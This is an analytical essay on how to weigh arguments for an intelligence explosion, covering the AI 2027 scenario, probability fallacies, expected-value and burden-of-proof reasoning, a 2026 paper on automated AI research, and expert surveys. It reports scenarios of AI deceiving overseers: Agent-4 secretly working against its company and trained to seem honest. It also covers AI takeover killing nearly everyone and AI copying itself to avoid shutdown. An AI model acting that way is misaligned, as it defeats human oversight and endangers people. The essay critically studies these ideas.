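Many people reply that an idea's resemblance to religion has no bearing on whether it is true. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross traced ideas about the singularity back to Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Christian who wanted science to raise the dead. In *[LINK] Charlie Stross*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who was less sympathetic to transhumanism than most there called this "guilt-by-association" that included some interesting history. Another commenter said that if Bringsjord thought the singularity improbable, he should just argue against it.

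The history of cosmology shows that a theory can resemble a religious story and still be supported by evidence. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it resembled Genesis. In the 1960s astronomers detected the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and most of them accepted the theory regardless of its author's religion.

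The origins of a belief matter when the belief is offered as evidence, as when someone argues for a singularity by saying that many brilliant engineers expect one. Suppose engineers raised on stories of a coming transformation would have a 90% chance of expecting a singularity if one were coming, and an 80% chance if not. Learning that they expect one should then raise a 50% estimate of its likelihood only to about 53%. If they would be equally likely to expect one either way, their opinion should not change the estimate. It should not even lower it, because an unreliable opinion is not evidence for the opposite view.

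Origins also matter for judgements that nobody else can check, such as which events belong on a chart of milestones. It helps to test for the suspected bias. For example, people who fear death might predict that human-level AI will arrive just in time to save them. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions and found that people did not tend to place AI near the end of their own lives. More than a third of the predictions placed it 15 to 25 years away, and predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Fear of death therefore explained the dates poorly, although something other than evidence seemed to be influencing them.

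Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic causes of changes in how much people worry about a danger. New evidence about the danger is an intrinsic cause, and anything else, such as a well-acted film, is extrinsic. An extrinsic cause can still bring people's worry closer to the right level, but only by luck.

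### A story with dates

The best-known recent singularity story is *AI 2027*, whose forecasts about AI research have held up fairly well so far. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw that version away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

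In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, and the fourth, Agent-4, secretly works against the company. In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the system. In one ending, the committee slows down and people stay in control. In the other, it races ahead and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. The authors wrote the second ending first because it seemed more plausible to them.

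Much of what makes the story gripping, such as the leak, the headline and the tense meetings, could be taken out without changing the forecast. Comparing Agent-4 to a chief executive who resents regulations makes it easy to imagine. But the reason to expect it to deceive people is that its training rewards honesty only where someone can check the answers, and elsewhere rewards answers that merely look honest. This claim matters to the second ending.

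*AI 2027* makes a weaker claim than its title suggests. Its authors call the story one of many possible futures and think progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than described. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their median dates were somewhat later. For example, if 2027 has a 15% chance and no other year has more than 10%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the odds are almost six to one against it.

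Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommends reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as fiction meant to win readers over to "millenarian thought", the belief that a total transformation of society is near. The two readings call for different checks, because only a forecast can be proved wrong when a predicted date passes.

### Why detail makes a story feel likelier

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, compares *AI 2027* to a psychology experiment. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he writes that people love vivid scenarios but are bad at estimating probabilities from them.

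The experiment comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Rating two things together as more probable than one of them alone is called the **conjunction fallacy**.

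Some psychologists object that the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had tried a version that said "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still made the mistake. The wording therefore explains only part of the effect. In another problem, about a health survey, the error rate fell from 65% to 25% when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 people fitted each description instead of what percentage did.

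Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. In 1982 they asked 115 professional forecasters to estimate the chance of events in the following year. One group gave a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union an average chance of 0.14%. The other group gave a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break 0.47%. The longer story could not be more probable, but the forecasters judged it over three times as likely because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. Neither group saw the other's question, so nobody could have misread one option by contrasting it with the other.

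A reader of *AI 2027* may make the same mistake by finding the whole story more believable than the bare statement that someone will build superintelligence by 2030. The story includes that statement, so it must be less probable.

Critics can make the opposite mistake. Marcus is right to say there is a very small chance that the future will go exactly as the scenario describes, but this is true of any equally detailed forecast, including one that later proves correct. The low probability of the whole story does not show whether superintelligence will arrive by 2030.

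### Ten steps at 80%

If a scenario needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Few people would guess a number that low after reading ten steps that each seemed likely.

The result depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. If each step has a 90% chance, the chance of all ten is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. The calculation cannot produce a precise forecast, because nobody can tell whether a step in this subject has an 80% or a 90% chance.

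Multiplying the ten 80% chances also assumes that each is the chance of a step succeeding if the earlier steps have succeeded. People often estimate the steps separately, and the steps may be correlated. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy to automate, which gives each step a 95% chance, or hard to automate, which gives each a 65% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten succeeding is 31%, almost three times the 11% from multiplying, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

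Sceptics sometimes get this wrong through what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. They divide an outcome into many stages, give each a modest probability, and multiply these to get a very small number. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so the later stages should get higher probabilities than the early ones.

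Some outcomes can also be reached in several ways. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) breaks a fast, catastrophic takeoff into conditions, some of which have alternatives. For instance, a superintelligent system must either already know enough to cause a catastrophe or learn it quickly. If the first has a 30% chance, and the second has a 40% chance when the first fails, the condition has a 58% chance of being met. Counting only one route would greatly understate the chance of catastrophe.

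Luuk's main doubt is about quick learning. An AI system that needs new physical technology has to run experiments, and being cleverer does not make a test finish sooner. Luuk accepts that this matters much less for purely digital attacks. Even people who disagree with him can use his list to say which condition they think is easier to meet, which a single number for the whole takeoff would not show.

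### What a scenario is good for

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo defend the method of their scenario *AI 2027* on similar grounds. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland complains that people talk of "some sort of AI takeover" without working out what it would look like. A concrete story gives others something definite to dispute. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that very few people were thinking about superintelligence through concrete stories.

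This has worked to some extent. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* quotes Alexander as wanting a scenario detailed enough that readers would say "no, that's totally wrong" and write their own, and it offers rival predictions for the same year. A commenter on the LessWrong version identified the original scenario's most important assumption, that AI progress will soon be super-exponential. If that assumption is wrong, the events the scenario places in late 2027 would come years later or not at all, even if its account of the politics is plausible.

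MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* criticizes the scenario's timing. MIRI is Yudkowsky's institute and shares the scenario's fears, but it calls the story "unrealistically smooth". People planning a project usually imagine it going well and so underestimate how long it will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Wars, regulations and scandals could interrupt AI development, and MIRI thinks the worst surprises would delay it by more than the best ones would speed it up. This is a good reason to expect the events later than the story has them, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will happen, since most interruptions end.

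Marcus also objects that the story gives no probabilities for other scenarios. That is only partly fair, because its supplements forecast when AI would reach various abilities and how fast it would then improve. But most readers will remember the story rather than the supplements. Printing a probability beside each major step would help protect those readers from the conjunction fallacy, though it would make the story less dramatic.

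### The stories sceptics tell

Sceptics also have stock phrases. The most successful, "the rapture of the nerds", goes back to Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). In some Christian beliefs, the Rapture is the moment when the faithful rise to meet Christ. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* uses the word in its title, but says that many clever people accept some version of the singularity. It also says that some versions leave out eternal life, and the label is inaccurate for those.

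*Singularity Watch* (First Things, 2008) quotes IEEE Spectrum's answer to why a journalist should doubt Kurzweil's claim that some people now alive will live indefinitely: "Because we all know it's wrong." Like Good's "unquestionably", this answer expresses certainty without giving a reason. The next sentence contains a better objection, that readers have to take the extrapolations on trust, and this applies to Kurzweil's milestone charts.

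Labels can also stay in use after the arguments made alongside them have failed. Mind Matters (2019) wrote of the "AI Church" and "the prophet Kurzweil", and claimed that AI could never write increasingly powerful software because computers cannot be creative. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, including code for more capable successors. Raw Story's *The right-wing politics of the 'Singularity'* (2018) said that belief even in "mildly human-like AI" required considerable delusion. Events have refuted both claims, but people who find the church comparison funny can still use it.

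Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, compares futurists with Harold Camping, an American preacher who predicted that the world would end in May 2011 and, when it didn't, recalculated the date as October. The comparison has some merit, because forecasts of human-level AI have slipped repeatedly since the 1940s, which is a reason to distrust new ones. But it doesn't fit Kurzweil, who has kept to 2029 and 2045 for about twenty years. Davis also calls the technology's backers a "billionaire boys' club", but this doesn't help estimate how fast software will improve.

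Sceptics also argue from anecdotes. *AI and the Singularity* (Logan and Braga, 2020), a collection of essays from both sides, describes how astronomers nearly missed the first gravitational waves detected from two colliding neutron stars. Automatic software reported a signal at only one detector, because a burst of noise had made it reject the signal at another. Reed Essick, a scientist, found the rejected signal when he checked the data by hand. The editors conclude that AI by itself "will never entirely replace human intelligence". One program's mistake, caught by a person, is not enough evidence for that conclusion, just as a single discovery by AI could not prove that people will soon be useless.

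In a more careful argument, Agar and Vilaça describe superintelligence as a "charismatic" threat, borrowing the sociologist Max Weber's word for people who seem to have exceptional powers. Conservationists see the same problem with animals, since the public cares far more about Siberian tigers than about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. Similarly, the *Terminator* films made Skynet, a computer that tries to wipe out humanity, more frightening than climate change. Agar and Vilaça think people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying too much about Skynet may keep them from worrying enough about duller dangers.

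They are probably right that films affect what people fear. But they say they have not estimated how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate nobody can tell whether people worry about it too much. They also say that climate change was dull and that people worried too little about it. A danger could be the subject of exciting films and still get less attention than it deserves. Their distinction also applies to sceptics. The phrase "the rapture of the nerds" is an extrinsic cause for worrying less, because it contains no evidence about AI.

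In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), which Logan and Braga reprint, Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, judged that most scepticism about superintelligence so far had been honest. But he warned that AI companies might come to promote it to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had promoted doubt about the harm from smoking. He thought the tactic would probably work, because the subject is so uncertain and there are plenty of sincere sceptics to quote.

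El Louadi suspects the opposite motive and calls the threat of superintelligence a hypothesis "amplified by a speculative financial bubble". Both suspicions could be right, since a company may want investors to expect enormous power and regulators to expect no danger. Neither motive is evidence of whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

Knowing a speaker's motives does help in deciding where to look for better evidence. Tobacco companies' internal documents showed that they knew more about the harm of smoking than they admitted in public. Public and private statements about AI can also be compared, as was possible with Anthropic's estimates of how much AI had sped up its research.

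## High stakes, urgency and the burden of proof

Many singularity arguments end with a demand, such as money for safety research, new laws or a halt to AI development. The people making these arguments often grant that an intelligence explosion is uncertain, but say the stakes are so high that we must act now. That can be a good argument, but it can also make readers forget how uncertain the explosion is.

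In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) described a pattern in debates about nanotechnology, which enthusiasts expected to bring brain implants and very long lives. Writers would introduce such a technology as a possibility in the first half of a sentence, then treat it as inevitable in the second. Nordmann called this the "if and then" syndrome.

In one of his examples, a writer asks readers to "consider the claim" that nanobiology will help people live longer. The next sentence is "Longer average lifetimes will mean more people on Earth." The writer then asks how many people the Earth can sustain. By using "will mean" instead of "would mean", the writer treats as fact a claim that readers had only agreed to consider.

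Nordmann does not object to conditional sentences in themselves. He accepts the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues at its current rate, because people responded by examining the "if", asking whether the trend would continue and whether they could stop it.

One way to test an urgent argument is to restate its prediction as a possibility and see whether the recommendation still follows. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) begin with "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than people within a decade, but soon write of challenges we must solve "to enjoy the fruits of the intelligence explosion", wording that assumes the explosion will happen. Changing "the" to "a possible" would make the sentence less stirring, but their case for preparing would still hold, because they argue that preparation is worthwhile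 even under uncertainty.

Nordmann also complained that ethical concern is scarce and that speculation wastes it. In a book on nanotechnology, the editors had written that even remote scenarios deserve attention if they are disruptive enough. Nordmann and Rip (2009) replied in *Mind the gap revisited* that discussing machines that read thoughts takes time away from discussing deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their personalities. They also noticed that nanotechnology's keenest promoters were the first to call for ethical debate, since a debate about its dangers makes its power more credible.

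Nordmann's critique fits AI less well than it fitted nanotechnology. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* restates the critique and argues that the method of ethical study should match the technology's maturity. AI already does part of the work of AI research, so the critique now applies mainly to the later steps, from faster research to an intelligence explosion and from an explosion to catastrophe.

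### A small chance of a very large loss

The usual defence of acting under uncertainty is expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will cause a loss of $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion. A programme that cost $10 billion and halved the chance would save $50 billion on average, so it would be well worth funding. People can accept this reasoning without believing that the loss is likely, just as they insure their houses without expecting a fire.

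The calculation also assumes that the programme would reduce the risk enough to justify its cost. If it reduced the chance only from 1% to 0.95%, it would save an expected $5 billion but cost $10 billion.

The other claim is that the programme has to start now. If a clear warning would come early enough for the programme to work just as well, it would be better to wait and spend the $10 billion only if the warning came, at an expected cost of about $100 million. But if the warning would come too late, waiting would lose the whole $50 billion. High stakes alone therefore don't justify urgency. Anyone who argues for acting now has to show that acting later would be less effective.

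### Pascal's mugging

Expected-value reasoning goes wrong when people can make up the numbers. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote a dialogue in which an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. Suppose a stranger asks you for $10 and promises to return tomorrow with something worth $100 billion to you. Even if you think there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected payoff is $100. If you lower your estimate to one in a trillion, he can bring the expected payoff back to $100 just by promising a thousand times as much.

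A singularity argument is flawed if it multiplies an invented probability by the value of everyone who might ever live, because the same method can support the opposite conclusion. Someone could claim there is a tiny chance that delaying AI will prevent a discovery that would have saved humanity, and the arithmetic would not favour either claim.

Defenders reply that some estimates are neither tiny nor invented, but an estimate can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. That is far from tiny, but few respondents can have calculated it.

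Estimates of r, the returns to research, do better on the second test because they come from historical data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of three areas of AI research that gave central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of the three intervals extend below 1, where an explosion driven by software alone would die out. These estimates leave both outcomes open, so they put the chance of an explosion far above one in a billion.

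The chance of catastrophe is lower than the chance that r is above 1, because three other conditions must also hold. AI has to take over all of AI research, scarce computing power must not stop the loop, and the result has to be disastrous. If the first two conditions and r being above 1 each had a 50% chance, and disaster then had a 10% chance, the total would be just over 1%. These figures are only illustrative, but anyone who wants to dismiss the danger as a mugging has to explain why the true figure is millions of times smaller. The case for drastic action, in turn, has to include arguments for the other three conditions as well as for r being above 1.

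### Studying, preparing and reorganising

"We should take this seriously" can mean that we should study the possibility, prepare for it or reorganise society around it. These conclusions need different amounts of evidence, just as a court needs more evidence to send someone to prison than to award damages. A measure breaks even when the probability of an intelligence explosion equals the measure's cost divided by the loss it would prevent if the explosion happened. This table uses invented sums to show how much that probability can vary.

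| Conclusion | Example | Cost | Loss prevented | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study it | Make companies report how much of their research AI does | $100 million | $100 billion | 0.1% |
| Prepare for it | Write emergency plans and stockpile medical defences | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 1% |
| Reorganise around it | Limit how fast AI may improve, worldwide | $2 trillion | $10 trillion | 20% |

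Studying the danger also produces results that are useful whether or not the danger is real. Much preparation is useful either way too, because a stockpile of medicines would help in an ordinary pandemic. A worldwide limit on AI would do a lot of harm if the danger were imaginary, since it would delay medicines and other benefits, and the powers needed to enforce it might be hard to take back. An argument that justifies studying the danger is therefore not enough to justify a worldwide limit. Nordmann, quoted in *Against nanoethics*, said that as a citizen he was "overtaxed" if he had to prepare for everything that the laws of nature allow.

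Those who wait for conclusive evidence may not get it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says experts disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the matter. An intelligence explosion may also be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. CSET still recommends preparing now. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes similar advice from the research organisation RAND, which wants the United States to spend money now to keep its options open. This is good advice for cheap and reversible measures, but it gives less support to irreversible ones, because they close off options.

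People can also favour a strict rule without expecting an intelligence explosion. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, distinguishes between delegating tasks to AI, automating a whole process, making faster progress and setting off an intelligence explosion. He expects people to remain a bottleneck, because some essential work is too hard to specify as a task. Yet he thinks fully automated self-improvement is a better target for regulation than the computing power used to train a model, because such automation could end human oversight whatever the pace of progress.

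### Who has to prove what

Thorstad places the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion, because their claim is extraordinary. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, places a burden on people who want to start one. He notes that the company Recursive describes its work as "safe, self-improving superintelligence", and argues that nobody can assert this while the risks are so poorly understood.

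Thorstad and Conitzer can both be right, because Thorstad is asking what we should believe and Conitzer is asking what a company should show before it exposes everyone else to a risk. Conitzer's point supports asking companies for evidence, but a failure to prove that something is safe does not show that catastrophe is likely.

Urgency can also be a reason to go faster. Companies and governments say that a rival will build self-improving AI anyway, so they might as well get the benefits. Conitzer models this as a game between two players. Each gains 1 by going ahead, but doing so causes expected damage of 1.5 to both. He assumes that the damage is no greater if both go ahead.

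If neither player goes ahead, each gets 0. If both do, each gets −0.5. If only one does, that player gets −0.5 and the other gets −1.5. A player who is certain that the rival will go ahead should therefore do the same, but one who expects the rival to hold back should hold back too. The argument for going ahead depends entirely on what the rival will do, which people often assume without evidence. This is another example of Nordmann's "if and then", because "if they build it" becomes "they will build it".

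### Does early action require a sudden explosion?

In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, a 2017 blog post collected in *Our Future*, Hanson argued that the main reason for society to worry about AI so early was the possibility that one project would suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. He thought this unlikely. If AI improved gradually and in many places, he argued, people could deal with most problems as they appeared, when they would know much more about the systems involved, and work done decades in advance would mostly be wasted.

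Hanson was right that suddenness strengthens the case for acting early, since it removes the chance to learn from small failures. But progress could be fast and dangerous without "foom". In a forum post about their paper, Moorhouse and MacAskill wrote that we should expect very rapid technological development even without a software feedback loop, and even if companies stopped increasing their computing power. New weapons or surveillance tools could then arrive faster than laws to control them, even if no single project had pulled ahead. An intelligence explosion could also happen suddenly across several companies if their systems improved together.

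The record since 2017 gives some support to each side. That year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly out of concern for safety. The method later became a standard part of training chatbots, so some early work proved useful. But the researchers developed it on existing AI systems, which is the kind of work Hanson's argument favours.

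### The Cambridge paper

The most prominent recent argument for urgency is the paper by Chan and colleagues, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper's evidence, conditional claims, urgency and authority all make it more persuasive, and each deserves a separate judgement.

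There is strong evidence that AI already does a growing share of AI research, but much weaker evidence that this will lead to an intelligence explosion. The paper acknowledges this and considers five possible obstacles.

| Possible obstacle | Would it prevent an explosion? | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Probably not | Limited historical data and simplified models |
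| Too little computing power for experiments | Mixed evidence | Unclear whether experiments must grow along with the largest models |
| Too little training data | Depends on the field | AI can test ideas about AI quickly, but biology needs slower experiments |
| Some tasks resist automation | Not necessarily | A theoretical model, with no data on which tasks these are |
| Training takes months | Unknown | No direct evidence |

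The paper's most quoted conditional claim is that a year's worth of progress at today's pace could eventually take about five weeks. The calculation starts with software efficiency that doubles every 4.5 months. It sets λ, the exponent for extra researchers, at 1.40 and β, for ideas getting harder to find, at 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. The paper openly assumes that AI does all the research, r stays the same and no other bottleneck appears.

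A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although the paper itself lists duplicated effort as an obstacle. If λ were 0.6, Forethought's middle value, and r stayed the same, the loop would still accelerate. But the tenfold speed-up would take about three years instead of a year and a half, giving governments twice as long to respond.

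That matters for the paper's closing appeal: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." The paper supports this with a substantive reason, which is that laws, institutions and physical defences can take years to set up, so people who start after the explosion begins may finish too late. This is the premise about timing that an expected-value argument needs. How much it supports depends on the speed of the explosion, which is one of the least certain numbers in the paper. The image of a closing window adds pressure but no further evidence.

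The authors mostly state their claims conditionally. They write that an explosion "could" happen and "would" have certain effects, and concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time. News reports were less careful. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, wrote that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, but later reported in the same article that the authors thought it far from certain.

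The recommendations in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* require different amounts of trust. The first priority, finding out how far companies have automated their research, needs little more than the evidence the paper presents. Emergency plans need only slightly more. The second priority includes both developing tools to verify a future agreement, which is preparation, and limiting how much AI may improve within a given period, which would reorganise an industry. The paper asks policymakers to "consider" such limits and warns that a government could abuse them to slow every company except a favourite. Its summary is more direct and lists "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" among ways to meet an urgent priority.

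### Insiders as witnesses

Much of the attention went to who the authors were. 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, called them an all-star line-up. Seven of them had also joined a warning in 2024, and a University of Oxford (2024) press release said the warning's co-authors included the world's most-cited computer scientist and China's first Turing Award winner. Such honours show that someone understands how AI works, but they are weaker evidence about how quickly research will run into diminishing returns or how long a government needs to respond.

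A better reason to listen to Pachocki and Clark is that they work at companies with unreleased models and internal records, and may see acceleration months before anyone else. A warning can also go against a company's interests, since it invites regulation. Conitzer doubts that any company would advertise its product by stressing how much damage it can do.

But insiders may gain from such a warning. It may excite investors, and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more than the companies that helped to write them. At least five of the paper's authors have ties to AI companies. One is Dawn Song, whom the paper lists only as a Berkeley professor. Stan notes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Song is also Meta's vice president of AI research. The authors wrote in a personal capacity, but readers weighing their interests would want to know about such ties.

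The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* recommends treating insiders' predictions with some skepticism, but adds that Hinton and Bengio, who are outside the companies, share them. Their agreement makes the predictions more credible because they have less to gain from a high share price. However, they also see less of the internal evidence, so they cannot fully confirm what the insiders report.

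The 22 signatures are also not independent observations. Davidson and Korinek, who both signed, wrote the paper containing the theoretical model of tasks that resist automation with two others. Some of the Anthropic figures come from a post that Clark co-wrote. Treating all these publications as separate sources would count some people twice.

Hinton wrote on 3 October that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many researchers at the frontier have only recently come to believe it could happen soon, according to 董. A recent change of mind is more informative than a decades-old belief, because it suggests that the researchers saw something new. But their incentives were also changing, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Knowing which results changed the researchers' minds would allow outsiders without shares to check those results.

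## Evidence on what persuades people

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers in August and September 2025 why they do or don't expect an intelligence explosion. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed: seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, three people elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. The interviewers found most of them through papers or workshops on related subjects, or through their own contacts. Such people have probably thought about self-improving AI more than most of their colleagues, so the interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each view is.

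Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at coding and then at AI research. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 doubted that growth would be explosive, mostly for technical reasons such as scarce computing power or data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to recognise the good ones.

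### Company researchers and academics

Researchers at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. One researcher who had left such a company attributed the difference to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", and added that people inside the companies had seen earlier objections proved false. Company researchers also regularly discussed AI self-improvement at work, with their leaders' encouragement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

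The failure of earlier objections is a real reason to expect faster progress, but it is weak evidence about whether the gains will compound. The risk of ridicule is not evidence on either question, but it may lead academics to hide their beliefs. If so, the two groups differ less than they appear to.

Some participants suggested that believers leave universities to join the companies. This could produce a large divide between university and company researchers without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of 1,000 academics expect an intelligence explosion, and that 30% of the believers but only 10% of the sceptics take company jobs. Believers would make up 75% of the researchers who moved and 44% of those who stayed. Interviewing people once cannot distinguish this effect from persuasion, so researchers would have to question the same people before and after they changed jobs.

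The divide may also widen if outsiders see less of the evidence. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release.

The participants also named results that would change their minds, and coding ability came up most often. A professor in China suggested 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. A doctoral student wanted to see AI propose a new way of refining trained models and show that it worked on a large one. Models now write far more code than they did in 2025, so a second round of interviews could check whether the people who named coding have become more confident. The results would be better evidence of what persuades them than their own predictions.

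### The effect of a question's wording

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked a larger group to judge a version of the singularity argument, which held that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of the 299 AI researchers who judged it, 29% thought it likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance and 47% thought it unlikely.

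Other respondents had to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimate of the chance that progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. Most therefore expected machine intelligence to transform the pace of progress, but doubted it would do so suddenly.

AI Impacts also used the survey to test the effect of wording. It asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. A writer can therefore make the researchers look bold or cautious by quoting only one of these dates.

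Questions about extinction showed a smaller effect. The 5% median mentioned earlier was for AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. When the question specified that people would be unable to control the AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so the higher figure fits the pattern of the conjunction fallacy.

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* said that the framing of the questions, and funding from groups worried about AI, had biased the AI Impacts survey towards alarm. The results support the claim that framing mattered, but not that it biased answers towards alarm, since one wording moved the predicted date for human-level machines into the next century. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Those with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to respond, but the ones who did gave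 answers about very bad outcomes similar to those of other respondents.

### Months of argument between forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict important events, has tried to change people's minds through long discussion. In 2022 it brought specialists together with superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world politics. The two groups estimated the risks facing humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 forecasters worked through four stages over several months. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

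Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill did not produce the agreement the organisers had hoped for. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives median estimates of 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

A smaller project in April and May 2023 paired people who disagreed even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

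| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 31 hours |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 hours |

The concerned group accounted for almost all the change in percentage points, although each group changed its estimate by a fifth of its original value. One estimate was still more than 160 times the other. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments, and the project had no comparison group to show how much they would have changed their estimates anyway.

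Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

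Both groups therefore accepted something close to Chalmers's equivalence premise, that human-level AI will exist, and disagreed about what would follow. The institute identified four main disputes:

- how soon AI would far exceed people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI
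- how well society would respond to the danger

Only the first of these is about an intelligence explosion, so the estimates of catastrophe are a poor measure of belief in such an explosion. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years differed much less. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would do severe harm, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being.

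The institute also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But participants expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour but gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The singularity argument is one of these, which may explain why it doesn't persuade them.

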